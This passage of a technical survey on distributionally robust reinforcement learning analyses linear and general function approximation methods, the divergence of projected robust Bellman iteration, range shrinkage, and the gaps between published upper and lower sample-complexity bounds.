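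The improvement in the error rate is much further from practical use. The term $d^{15}H^{13}/K$ comes from early episodes in which the variance estimates are still unreliable, and the proof assumes the maximum loss in each. With $d=10$ and $H=20$, this term alone stays above 1 until about $8\times10^{31}$ episodes, whereas the published rate for DR-LSVI-UCB gives an error of 1 at 1.6 billion episodes. The theorem shows that a rate linear in $d$ is possible in the limit, but not that We-DRIVE-U learns faster at any feasible sample size. A lower bound in the same paper is within a factor of $\sqrt H$ of the leading term when $d\ge H$.

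### Staying close to a reference policy

Both algorithms pick the action with the highest estimated value, which is hard when actions are continuous or very numerous. DR-RPO, the algorithm in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, replaces this choice with a random one. It subtracts $\frac1\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s))$ from the reward at each step, where $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as the treatment rule that doctors already follow. The best policy then has an explicit form:

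$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\eta\,Q(s,a)} .$$

A small $\eta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and a large one makes it nearly greedy.

DR-RPO drops the maximisation over actions and therefore the deterministic policy. It keeps almost everything else, including the linear MDP with known features, the fail state, the bonus built from $d$ terms and, for its final rate, exploratory features. Its reported rate is $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$, as for DR-LSVI-UCB, but with an additional logarithm of the size of the action space. The printed theorem has an extra factor of $d$, which appears to be a mistake because the bonus multiplier is of the same order in both algorithms.

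This rate measures the distance from the best regularised policy, which may be a poor robust policy. With a uniform reference over $A$ actions, the KL penalty of any policy is at most $\log A$ per step, so the best regularised policy loses at most $H\log A/\eta$ in ordinary robust value. With 16 actions, $H=20$ and $\eta=10$, this bound is 5.5, and more data do not reduce it. A designer who trusts the reference policy may accept this loss, but otherwise $\eta$ should be large.

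With the penalty, the fail state may also no longer have the lowest value. Its value is zero, and a policy far from the reference can have a negative regularised value in some states. The short form of the TV dual therefore holds for the best regularised policy, whose value is never negative, but not for every policy.

DR-RPO also covers the variant in which the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of TV distance instead of facing a fixed radius. With a fail state, the worst case for each factor is then the nominal mean of the value clipped at $\lambda$. All factors share this ceiling, so the worst case at a state-action pair is

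$$\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mathbb E_{\mu_{h,i}^0}[V]_\lambda=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h^0(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')]_\lambda .$$

One regression estimates it, and the split into factors does not matter. The ordinary bonus $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ would therefore be enough, and the elliptical potential lemma would bound it without exploratory features. The paper nevertheless uses the $d$-term bonus and the exploration assumption for both variants. Using a penalty instead of a radius is the simplest way to avoid the assumption, if the designer can accept the coarse control over the adversary described earlier.

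### Later results with linear features

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, from December 2025, reports a rate for $d$-rectangular linear models with TV distance, assuming a fail state but no exploratory features. Its bound on average suboptimality, $dH^2\min\{H,1/\rho\}/\sqrt K$, is larger than We-DRIVE-U's leading term by a factor of $H$. The two-action example shows that no such bound can hold for all $d$-rectangular models, because no algorithm can learn from nominal data which action is better. The example does not contradict the paper's main theorem, which concerns balls around each state-action pair. With those balls, the mixed action has a worst case of 2.2 however it splits into factors. The paper also cautions that its linear rates do not imply that arbitrary linear robust problems are learnable online.

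Work on several interacting learners runs into the same two obstacles. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the hard pair to two-player games. No nominal episode visits the bad state, so the players learn nothing about how it behaves. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) includes linear zero-sum games as a special case, but its September 2026 analysis still requires nominal play to cover the feature directions that matter in the worst case.

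## Learning robust values when the dynamics are not linear

A linear MDP needs features that describe the dynamics, and designers can rarely be sure they have them. The assumption that a few features can approximate the value function is more plausible. For example, the value of a robot's state may vary smoothly with its speed and tilt even if its next-state distribution is not a combination of a few factor distributions. The methods in this section assume only that the value function is approximately linear in the features, and they allow any transition kernel.

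Most of this work uses an infinite horizon with a discount factor $\gamma<1$, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With rewards in $[0,1]$, values are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma=0.95$. The robust Bellman operator is then

$$(\mathcal TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{q}\mathbb E_{s'\sim q}[V(s')],$$

where $q$ ranges over a ball around the nominal distribution of each state-action pair. $V(s')$ averages $Q(s',\cdot)$ over the actions of a fixed policy, or takes the maximum if the goal is the best policy. Applying $\mathcal T$ repeatedly converges to the robust Q-function, because each application shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $1/\gamma$.

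### The projected equation and how iteration can diverge

The result of a worst-case step is usually not linear in the features, so the learner replaces it with the closest linear function. Write $\Pi$ for this projection, which is least squares weighted by how often each state or state-action pair occurs in the data. The learner then looks for weights $\theta$ that solve the projected robust Bellman equation,

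$$Q_\theta=\Pi\,\mathcal T Q_\theta,\qquad Q_\theta(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle .$$

Repeatedly applying $\Pi\mathcal T$, the obvious method, can diverge. One example is an environment with two states and one action. From either state, the nominal kernel leads to each state with probability 0.5. The reward is always zero, so the robust value is zero at every radius. The single feature is 0.5 in the first state and 1 in the second, so a weight $w$ gives the values $w/2$ and $w$.

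Let $\gamma=0.95$ and the TV radius be 0.4, and start from a negative $w$. The second state now has the lower value, so the adversary raises its probability to 0.9. The worst-case step gives both states the value

$$x=0.95\,(0.1\times w/2+0.9\times w)\approx0.90\,w .$$

No weight gives the two states equal values. Least squares gives $1.2x$, so the new weight is about $1.083w$, and after 50 iterations the error is 54 times as large. Without the adversary, the weight would be multiplied by 0.855 at each iteration and the iteration would converge. The iteration starts to diverge at a radius of about 0.25.

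The problem arises because the two operations control error in different norms. The worst-case step shrinks the largest error over states. Projection cannot increase the weighted average of squared errors, but it can increase the largest error, here by 20%. This increase is harmless in ordinary evaluation of a fixed policy, because the kernel in the Bellman equation also generates the data, and the Bellman step then shrinks the weighted average too. The worst-case kernel can differ from the one that generates the data, so the worst-case step may not shrink that average.

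### A sufficient condition for contraction

One can restore the link by requiring the worst-case kernels to stay close to the kernel that generates the data. Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $\hat P$ be the state-to-state kernel behind the data, with stationary distribution $\omega$. Suppose that for some $\beta<1$

$$\gamma\,P(s'\,|\,s,\pi(s))\;\le\;\beta\,\hat P(s'\,|\,s)\qquad\text{for every } P \text{ in the ambiguity set and all } s,s'.$$

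Let $y$ and $z$ be two guesses at the value function, and let $q$ be the worst distribution for $z$ at state $s$. Since $q$ need not be the worst for $y$,

$$\mathcal Ty(s)-\mathcal Tz(s)\;\le\;\gamma\,\mathbb E_q[y-z]\;\le\;\gamma\,\mathbb E_q|y-z|\;\le\;\beta\,\mathbb E_{\hat P(\cdot|s)}|y-z| .$$

The same bound holds with $y$ and $z$ exchanged. Now square both sides and average over $\omega$. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and one step of $\hat P$ leaves $\omega$ unchanged, so

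$$\|\mathcal Ty-\mathcal Tz\|_\omega\le\beta\,\|y-z\|_\omega .$$

Projection does not increase this norm. $\Pi\mathcal T$ is therefore a contraction, and the iteration converges to a unique solution.

This argument comes from Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint of work they published in 2014. The condition is very restrictive for TV balls. If the nominal model makes a transition with probability $p$, the adversary can raise that to $p+\rho$, so the condition needs $\rho<p(1/\gamma-1)$, or $\rho<p/19$ at $\gamma=0.95$. A single transition with nominal probability 0.1 then limits the radius to about 0.005, and one with nominal probability zero rules out every positive radius. The condition is far from necessary in the two-state example, where it allows a radius of only 0.026 but that iteration doesn't start to diverge until the radius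 is ten times larger. It is still hard to relax in general, as Tamar and colleagues report that the iteration may diverge even when the condition fails in only one state and the learner stores that state's value exactly.

They allow two exceptions. First, if the features only average values over groups of states, as when the designer sorts states into bins, projection cannot increase the largest error and the iteration converges at any radius. Second, transitions to terminal states need not satisfy the inequality, because those states have zero value by definition.

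The fail state is a terminal state in this sense. A TV adversary can therefore minimize the value without making any transition more likely except those to the fail state, and a designer can restrict the ambiguity set to kernels of this kind without changing the robust value. For data from the policy under evaluation, the condition then holds with $\beta=\gamma$ at every radius. So a fail state, which online learners needed for statistical reasons, also makes projected evaluation stable.

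### What the early algorithms required

Tamar and colleagues treated the ambiguity set as known and used sampling only because the state space was too large to process every state. They tested the method on American put options. In stopping problems like this one, the condition holds for all policies if it holds for the policy that never exercises. With a nominal probability of 0.5 for a price rise and $\gamma=0.95$, the condition allows probabilities between 0.474 and 0.526. Over 200 repetitions, the robust policy earned more in the worst outcomes and less in the best ones.

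A learner that sees only sampled transitions has a further problem. It may know that the real probabilities lie within some distance of the simulator's, but if it doesn't know the simulator's probabilities, it cannot tell which perturbations would make one of them negative. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, let the learner ignore this constraint and use a larger proxy set. Let $u$ be the largest distance from a perturbation in the proxy set to the nearest valid one, as a sum of absolute differences. For Q-learning with a table, they prove convergence if $\gamma(1+u)<1$, with an error relative to the largest Q-value of at most

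$$\frac{\gamma u}{1-\gamma(1+u)} .$$

At $\gamma=0.95$ the condition requires $u<0.053$. The error bound is 23% at $u=0.01$ and 1,900% at $u=0.05$, so the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful well before the condition fails. Roy and colleagues also need a similar assumption for linear features. For other smooth function classes, they give gradient methods that reach a local minimum of a projected error.

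*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2020; published in 2021) extended the approach to multi-step updates. An exact multi-step update would take a worst case of values that already contain a worst case, which is hard to estimate from sampled paths. Panaganti and Kalathil instead take the worst case of the current value function once and add it up along the nominal path. This leaves the solution unchanged if the ambiguity set is exact. They used this update to build a policy iteration method with an error bound for the policy at every iteration, but they still need $\gamma P\le\beta\hat P$ and also use a proxy set.

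### Robust Q-learning with a frozen target

*Finite-Time Bounds for Distributionally Robust TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Srikant and Murthy, 2025) removes the restriction on the discount factor. Its first version evaluates a fixed policy by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the weights after every transition. A revised version uses Q-learning. Both use a single stream of nominal data and a ball around each state-action distribution.

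Besides the instability of $\Pi\mathcal T$, they had to deal with a bias. The TV dual maximises over a ceiling $\alpha$, and the maximum has to come after the average. Choosing the best ceiling separately for each observed transition gives $(1-\rho)\,\mathbb E[V]+\rho V_{\min}$ on average. For the outcomes worth 0, 4 and 10 in the section on distances, that is 5.28 at $\rho=0.2$, whereas the true worst case is 4.6. Some earlier authors avoided the bias by switching to contamination sets, for which the first formula happens to be exact. Mandal and colleagues instead learn the ceilings alongside the Q-function, as a linear function $\alpha(s,a)=\langle\psi(s,a),\nu\rangle$ of a second set of features. In outline, the Q-learning algorithm repeats these steps $T$ times:

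1. Freeze the current weights as a target. Clip the Q-function they define to $\pm1/(1-\gamma)$, and let $\hat V(s)$ be its highest value in each state.
2. Follow a fixed behaviour policy for $K$ transitions. After each transition $(s,a,s')$, make two updates:
   - Fast update: raise the ceiling if $\hat V(s')$ is above it and lower it otherwise, $\nu\leftarrow\nu+b_k\,(g-\rho)\,\psi(s,a)$, where $g$ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Then scale $\nu$ back if it has grown beyond a fixed length.
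   - Slow update: move the Q-function towards the worst-case target, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+a_k\,(Y-\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle)\,\phi(s,a)$, with
$$Y=r(s,a)+\gamma\big(\min\{\hat V(s'),\alpha(s,a)\}-\rho\,\alpha(s,a)+\rho\min_{s''}\hat V(s'')\big).$$
3. Make the final $\theta$ the new target.

The fast update stops drifting when the ceiling reaches its optimal level, where $\hat V(s')$ exceeds it with probability $\rho$. The steps $b_k$ of this update shrink more slowly than $a_k$, so the ceilings have nearly settled by the time they matter to the Q-function. With the target frozen, the slow update is an ordinary regression on a fixed function and cannot diverge. In the Q-learning version, $g$ rises continuously from 0 to 1 over an interval of width $1/L$ around the ceiling, because the proof for dependent samples needs a continuous gradient. This smoothing changes the dual objective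 by at most $1/(8L)$.

The assumptions are that the state and action spaces are finite, that the data come from a chain that keeps returning to every state without a fixed period, and that the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ in the data has smallest eigenvalue $\mu>0$. Two approximation errors also enter. The first is the worst error from projecting a robust backup,

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}=\sup_{Q}\big\|\mathrm{Clip}(\Pi\mathcal TQ)-\mathcal TQ\big\|_\infty ,$$

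over all clipped linear functions $Q$. The second, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}}$, is the loss in the dual from using linear ceilings. For policy evaluation, the expected largest error of the final estimate is at most

$$\gamma^T\,\|Q_0-Q^\pi\|_\infty+\frac{\mathrm{Res}(K)}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}}}{\mu(1-\gamma)} ,$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the robust Q-function, $Q_0$ the first estimate and $\mathrm{Res}(K)$ the error left after $K$ inner steps. The outer loop of Q-learning has the same structure, and its greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the error in the Q-function.

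More data shrink only the first two terms. With steps $a_k=c/(k+1)$ and $c>2/\mu$, the residual is of order $1/\sqrt K$. Since $\mu$ is at most $1/d$, this requires $c>2d$. With a smaller $c$, the proven rate can be much slower. For example, when $\mu=0.1$ and $c=1$, it is $K^{-0.025}$, and at that rate halving the residual takes about a trillion times as many samples.

The first version reports a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for policy evaluation, up to a logarithmic factor, but this figure is uncertain. The revised version reports $1/\varepsilon^4$ for Q-learning. The first version also covered Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between states. The revision leaves that case to future work because the Wasserstein dual is not smooth. The TV dual has the same problem unless it is smoothed.

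The revision also restores the term $\rho\min\hat V$, which was missing from the first version's dual. Without it, an environment with a reward of 1 at every step would have a robust value of 4.2 at $\gamma=0.95$ and $\rho=0.2$, instead of the correct 20. But unless there is a fail state, computing the term requires searching all states each time the target changes.

### How much the approximation terms hide

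The bound has no condition on $\gamma$ or $\rho$ because $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$ accounts for the instability. In the two-state example, clipping at $\pm20$ stops the divergence, but the exact version of the outer loop, started from a negative weight, then converges to about $-10.9$ and $-20$, although both true values are zero. The theorem still holds, since $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$ is at least 7.2 here and the bound is at least 145. Clipping at zero, which non-negative rewards would justify, gives the right answer in this case. Convergence in this theorem means that the estimates reach a neighbourhood of the robust Q-function whose size depends on the features. Within that neighbourhood, they may be poor or keep changing.

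The multipliers are large even when the features are good. For $\gamma=0.95$, $d=10$ and the best possible $\mu$ of 0.1, a projection error of 0.01 adds 0.2 to the bound on the Q-function, and a dual error of 0.01 adds 4. The bound on the greedy policy's loss is 38 times as large, so the projection error contributes 7.6 and the dual error contributes far more than the maximum value of 20. These are worst-case figures, and a particular problem may be better, but a practitioner can't check this by measuring $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$ because it is a supremum over all states and all functions in the class.

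*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives a sharper description of the error for a related two-time-scale method, but only in the tabular setting. The method replaces the worst case over a small KL ball of radius $\rho$ with the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations, which it estimates from running averages of the value and its square. After $n$ iterations, the estimation error is approximately normal, with a standard deviation that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Linear features could estimate the same two averages, but the proof relies on contraction in the maximum norm, which can fail after projection onto the features. The proof also requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\rho})<1$, or $\rho<0.0014$ at $\gamma=0.95$, and a fresh sample from every state-action pair at each iteration.

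### General function classes

A designer can also replace linear value functions with a richer class $\mathcal F$, such as neural networks. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* analyses an online learner of this kind with a finite horizon. The learner keeps every function in $\mathcal F$ whose robust Bellman equation fits the data so far and acts on the most optimistic one. It uses a second class of functions to represent the ceilings.

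How long such a learner needs depends on how often new policies can reveal errors that earlier ones did not. The paper measures this by the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. For a candidate $f$, the residual $f-\mathcal Tf$ shows where $f$ violates the robust Bellman equation. The dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy exposes a large average residual in some candidate whose residuals were small under all the earlier policies. The regret bound depends on this dimension and the size of the function classes, not on the number of states.

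This framework assumes completeness, meaning that the robust backup $\mathcal Tf$ of every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ lies at least approximately in $\mathcal F$. This is stronger than assuming that $\mathcal F$ can represent the robust Q-function, and it replaces the linear MDP assumption in the proof.

The paper's linear rate for TV distance, quoted in the previous section, depends on this completeness assumption. Linear functions are complete for a linear MDP with a $d$-rectangular set, but the two-action example rules out a linear rate in that setting. With the main theorem's balls, the robust backup of a linear function is usually not linear, so completeness usually fails. Neither choice of set therefore supports the linear rate in general. A class that also contained the maxima over ceilings would be complete, but it is much richer than the linear class, and the $d$ in the rate does not measure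 its complexity.

Finding the most optimistic function that fits the data is a hard optimisation problem for most nonlinear classes, so the regret bound describes how much data would be enough for a learner that could solve it.

### When to give up the linear model

If the nominal kernel is close to linear in known features, a linear MDP with a $d$-rectangular set is a better choice than projected Q-learning. It makes the robust Q-function linear by construction, whereas the ball in projected Q-learning creates an approximation error. By the argument in the section on misspecification, a ball of radius 0.1 keeps the backup within about 0.95 of a linear function when values lie between 0 and 20. Dividing by $1-\gamma=0.05$ gives an error bound of 19, nearly the full range of values, even when the nominal model is exactly linear in the features.

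Projected methods suit problems where the designer chose the features to describe values, as Tamar and colleagues did for options with smooth bumps over price and time. They also suit data that arrive as one long stream, since each update needs only the latest transition and the current weights. The safest use is to evaluate an existing policy on its own data, with either a fail state or features that average over groups of states, because the iteration then provably contracts. Learning a new policy is riskier because the behaviour policy has to cover all the feature directions without an exploration bonus, and the greedy policy magnifies any remaining error.

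General function classes make sense when no plausible set of linear features exists. A designer using a neural network cannot verify completeness or compute the dimension, so evidence that the policy is robust has to come from tests in perturbed environments.

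## How the radius changes the number of samples needed

The proven bounds on the number of episodes needed to learn a robust policy fall as $\rho$ grows, even though a larger TV ball gives the adversary more power. This happens because a stronger adversary makes the states closer in value. Wherever the robot is, the adversary can send a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state, so no state can be worth much more than the worst one.

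### Range shrinkage

Fix a policy, and let $R_h$ be the gap between its highest and lowest robust values at step $h$. Suppose $s_{\min}$ is the state with the lowest value $m$ at step $h+1$, and $M$ is the highest value there. The adversary can replace every factor distribution $\mu_i^0$ by

$$(1-\rho)\,\mu_i^0+\rho\,\delta_{s_{\min}},$$

where $\delta_{s_{\min}}$ puts all its probability on $s_{\min}$. This moves at most $\rho$ of the probability, so the result is in the set. The true worst case can only be lower, and rewards are at most 1, so every value at step $h$ is at most $1+(1-\rho)M+\rho m$. It is also at least $m$, because rewards are non-negative and no average falls below the minimum. Subtracting gives

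$$R_h\le1+(1-\rho)R_{h+1},\quad R_{H+1}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_1\le\frac{1-(1-\rho)^H}{\rho}\le\min\{1/\rho,\,H\}.$$

Liu and Xu proved this bound for $d$-rectangular sets in 2024 and called the effect range shrinkage. They credit earlier work on tabular problems with first observing a similar effect. For $H=50$, the bound is 39.5 at $\rho=0.01$, 9.9 at $\rho=0.1$ and 2.0 at $\rho=0.5$. A robot that earns 1 per step until it breaks attains the bound. The simpler expression $\min\{1/\rho,H\}$ overestimates the bound by a factor of at most 1.6.

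The mixture above is usually not the worst-case distribution, although Liu and Xu call it that in their informal explanation. For the earlier outcomes worth 0, 4 and 10, the mixture gives a mean of 5.28 at $\rho=0.2$. The true worst case is 4.6, because the adversary can lower the mean further by taking all the probability it moves from the best outcome. The lemma still holds because its proof only requires the mixture to be in the set.

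The proof needs an adversary who can reach the worst state from any state, and many uncertainty sets don't allow that. In a linear mixture, a TV ball around the weights lets the adversary shift weight only to the worst candidate kernel. If every candidate keeps a steady robot steady, a steady robot's value stays at $H$ whatever the radius. KL and chi-square balls have the same limitation, because they allow only transitions that are possible under the nominal model.

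### Robustness as discounting

When there is a fail state, range shrinkage has a familiar interpretation. The section on learning by interaction showed that the worst-case average is then $1-\rho$ times another worst case, in which the adversary may raise each probability by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho)$. Applying this at every step gives

$$V_1^{\pi,\rho}(s_1)=\min_{P}\;\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}(1-\rho)^{h-1}r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

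where $P$ ranges over kernels that obey this weaker limit. The robust value is therefore a discounted value with discount factor $1-\rho$, and a milder adversary remains. At $\rho=0.1$, a reward at step 30 counts for about 5% of its face value.

A useful consequence is that late steps barely matter. Under a worst kernel the robot is still running after $n$ steps with probability at most $(1-\rho)^n$, and what it could still earn is worth at most $1/\rho$. A learner that ignores everything after step $n$ loses at most

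$$\frac{(1-\rho)^n}{\rho}$$

of robust value. At $\rho=0.5$ this is below 0.02 after seven steps, even if the task lasts for thousands.

Without a fail state there is no such discount. The spread of values still shrinks, but the process continues from the worst state, so mistakes can accumulate until step $H$. In the pair of environments where no learner could tell which recovery worked, the wrong choice at $\rho=0.1$ lowered the value by 3.5 over 20 steps, and that loss would keep growing with the horizon.

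### Upper bounds

Regression is more accurate when its targets vary less, and next-step values cannot vary by more than their range. For a $d$-rectangular TV set, the variance-weighted algorithms turn this into a rate. Their error at one step is roughly a multiplier of order $\sqrt d$, times noise of order $\min\{1/\rho,H\}$, times $\sqrt{d/K}$ for data that cover all feature directions evenly. Adding up $H$ steps gives

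$$\frac{dH\min\{1/\rho,\,H\}}{\sqrt K}.$$

Liu and Xu proved this rate in 2024 for the offline algorithm VA-DRPVI. Later that year, Liu and colleagues proved it for the online algorithm We-DRIVE-U, with two further terms discussed below. The 2025 linear bounds discussed earlier do not improve on this rate.

The unweighted algorithms could also use the smaller range by clipping their value estimates at a lower ceiling. They currently clip at $H-h+1$, but under the fail-state assumption no robust value at step $h$ exceeds $(1-(1-\rho)^{H-h+1})/\rho$, which can be computed in advance from $\rho$ and $H$. Clipping at this bound would keep optimistic estimates at or above the true optimum and pessimistic estimates pessimistic. The noise in the regression targets would then have order $\min\{1/\rho,H\}$, and the multiplier $\beta$ would shrink in proportion. DRPVI would achieve the same rate as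 VA-DRPVI without a second log. For DR-LSVI-UCB, the large-sample argument given earlier yields $d^{3/2}H\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt K$, which is worse than We-DRIVE-U's leading term by a factor of $\sqrt d$ but comes with a far shorter start-up phase.

### The online lower bound and a gap in its proof

Liu and colleagues also published a lower bound in 2024. For $\rho\le3/4$, $H\ge6$ and $K\ge9d^2H/32$, it states that every online algorithm has average suboptimality of order at least

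$$\frac{d\sqrt H\,\min\{1/\rho,\,H\}}{\sqrt K}$$

on some $d$-rectangular problem. This is the upper bound with $\sqrt H$ in place of $H$.

The hard instances adapt a construction for ordinary linear models. Each can be pictured as a robot walking down a corridor with one door per step. At each door the robot sets $d$ switches up or down, and the door opens with probability close to $1/H$, slightly more if most switches match a hidden pattern and slightly less otherwise. The robot earns 1 per step in the room behind any door and nothing in the corridor. It never breaks in the nominal environment, but under the worst kernel it breaks with probability $\rho$ at each step, wherever it is.

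Each switch changes the opening probability by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{HK}$, too small to detect reliably in $K$ episodes, so any learner gets a fixed share of the switches wrong. A larger radius does not make the patterns any easier to learn, because the data come from the nominal environment. It does change the cost of a mistake, since being in the room is worth only about $\min\{1/\rho,H\}$. With $d$ switches at each of $H/2$ doors, the total loss has order

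$$dH\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{HK}}\times\min\{1/\rho,H\}=\frac{d\sqrt H\min\{1/\rho,H\}}{\sqrt K}.$$

This count treats all $H/2$ doors as equally important, which is wrong when $\rho$ is large. A mistake at door $h$ matters only if the robot is still running when it gets there, which has probability at most $(1-\rho)^{h-1}$ under the worst kernel. The published proof first writes the robust value correctly, with these factors, but then uses a recursion that omits a factor of $1-\rho$ at every step. The instances themselves confirm the error. At $\rho=0.5$ and $H=50$, even the best policy has a robust value of only about 0.05, and this value shrinks in proportion to $1/H$. The claimed loss at the smallest permitted $K$ does not shrink with $H$, so for long enough horizons it would exceed the best policy's robust value, which is the most any policy can lose.

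For $\rho$ up to about $1/H$ the missing factors are close to 1 and the result stands. It then has order $dH^{3/2}/\sqrt K$, the same as the lower bound for ordinary linear models. For larger radii the construction can be repaired by letting doors open with probability near $\rho$ instead of $1/H$. Only the first $1/\rho$ doors or so count, and the same calculation gives

$$\frac{d\,\min\{1/\rho,\,H\}^{3/2}}{\sqrt K}$$

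for $\rho$ up to about $1/3$.

At $\rho=1$, the adversary can choose any next state, so the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The rewards are known, so the learner needs no data. The paper's abstract describes We-DRIVE-U as near-optimal for every $\rho$ up to 1, which therefore cannot be right at $\rho=1$.

### What is left of the gap

Liu and colleagues say their two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$, and they make a conjecture for each end of the range of $\rho$. For $\rho$ of order $1/H$, they expect the upper bound to improve to $dH^{3/2}/\sqrt K$. Their proof allows for the maximum variance at every step, which adds up to order $H^3$ over an episode. But random deviations at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most of order $H^2$. Proofs for ordinary and tabular problems use this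 to save a factor of $\sqrt H$. Liu and colleagues could not connect it to the sum of $d$ separate regression errors that a $d$-rectangular set produces.

At a constant radius, they expect the lower bound to rise to $dH/\sqrt K$. The discounting argument rules this out for problems with a fail state and exploratory features, which are the ones their upper bound covers. A learner can stop planning after about $(1/\rho)\log(2/(\rho\varepsilon))$ steps and lose at most $\varepsilon/2$. Replacing $H$ by this number in the upper bound gives, up to logarithms,

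$$\frac{d\,\min\{1/\rho,\,H\}^2}{\sqrt K}$$

for large $K$. At a fixed radius this hardly grows with the horizon. The remaining gap to the repaired lower bound is $\sqrt{\min\{1/\rho,H\}}$, which equals $\sqrt H$ at small radii and is a constant at constant ones.

The upper and lower bounds are also not directly comparable, because the upper bound assumes exploratory features and the corridor problems used for the lower bound lack them, since every episode starts at the same door. So the lower bound does not show how hard problems with exploratory features are. Without exploratory features, the loss may not go to zero at all, as the earlier example of two indistinguishable actions shows.

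### The offline lower bound

The offline theory does not have this mismatch, since its hard instances satisfy the full-coverage assumption. Liu and Xu proved in 2024 that, for $\rho\le3/4$ and $K$ above order $d^6$, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a constant multiple of the quantity in DRPVI's upper bound, with the multiplier $\beta$ removed and $\Lambda_h$ replaced by its variance-weighted counterpart $\Sigma_h$. This quantity sums the regression uncertainty in each feature along the path of the best robust policy, under the least favourable kernel in the set. VA-DRPVI's upper bound is the same quantity times a multiplier of order $\sqrt d$, so the upper and lower bounds differ by order $\sqrt d$, with no extra power of $H$. The proof uses Assouad's method, which reduces learning to guessing many hidden signs and requires the losses from separate wrong guesses to add up. Liu and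 Xu had to design instances with this property, because a worst case is not linear in the model and the losses generally do not add up.

The lower bound contains no explicit function of $\rho$, but the radius affects it in two opposite ways. A larger radius lowers the variances in $\Sigma_h$, which reduces the bound. It also widens the choice of least favourable kernel, which can only increase it. The rate with $\min\{1/\rho,H\}$ reflects only the first effect, because full coverage caps the second.

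With an uneven log, the second effect can be just as large. The section on logged data described a robot that loses its balance with probability 0.001 in the simulator. For that robot, the coverage measure that multiplies the number of episodes is about 41 at $\rho=0.2$ and about 161 at $\rho=0.4$, close to four times as large. Over a long horizon, doubling the radius halves the range, which would cut the number of episodes by a factor of four. If a bound contained both factors, they would cancel, and the larger radius would not reduce the number of episodes.

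### Does robustness save data?

Consider $d=10$ features and $H=50$ steps. Setting the leading term of the upper bound equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $K=d^2H^2\min\{1/\rho,H\}^2/\varepsilon^2$, without constants or logarithms:

| Radius | Range of values | Episodes for $\varepsilon=1$ | Episodes for an error of 2% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho\to0$ | 50 | $6\times10^8$ | $6\times10^8$ |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 10 | $2.5\times10^7$ | $6\times10^8$ |
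| $\rho=0.5$ | 2 | $10^6$ | $6\times10^8$ |

The number of episodes needed falls by more than 99.8% between a tiny radius and 0.5 because the error is held at 1 while the range shrinks. An error of 1 is 2% of the range in the top row and half of it in the bottom row. At $\rho=0.5$ with a fail state, even a policy chosen without any data loses at most 2. If the error is instead a fixed fraction of the range, the factor $\min\{1/\rho,H\}$ cancels and every radius needs the same number of episodes.

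The robust bound is also inflated as $\rho$ approaches 0, where the problem becomes ordinary learning. The optimal rate for ordinary learning with linear models is $dH^{3/2}/\sqrt K$, or about $1.25\times10^7$ episodes for $\varepsilon=1$. The robust bound is 50 times higher near $\rho=0$ because its proof is loose there. At $\rho=0.1$ it still requires twice as many episodes as ordinary learning, and it drops below the ordinary figure only once $\rho$ exceeds $1/\sqrt H$, or 0.14. Liu and colleagues rightly note that at a constant radius their rate beats the lower bound for ordinary linear models, but the two rates measure error on different scales, and only the robust guarantee needs exploratory features.

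When there is a fail state and $\rho H$ is large, planning fewer steps ahead substantially reduces the number of episodes needed. At $\rho=0.5$, 2% of the range is 0.04. A learner that plans only seven steps ahead loses less than half of this, and the same formula then gives about $5\times10^7$ episodes instead of $6\times10^8$. The learner needs fewer episodes because it doesn't have to learn about late rewards, which have little weight in the robust objective. At $\rho=0.1$ and $H=50$, the weight on later rewards falls too slowly for this to help.

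All of these figures use only the leading term. We-DRIVE-U's full bound, given earlier, also contains $H^{3/2}/\sqrt K$ and $d^{15}H^{13}/K$. The term $H^{3/2}/\sqrt K$ is negligible if $d\ge H$, but here $d$ is 10, and at $\rho=0.5$ the term raises the count from 1 million to 1.8 million. The last term is much larger. For $d=10$ and $H=50$ it exceeds 1 until $K$ reaches about $10^{37}$, so a guaranteed error of 1 requires about $10^{37}$ episodes at every radius, and $\rho$ has no visible effect on the guarantee. At $\rho=0.5$, the leading term exceeds the last term only beyond about $10^{68}$ episodes, when the bound is already near $10^{-31}$.

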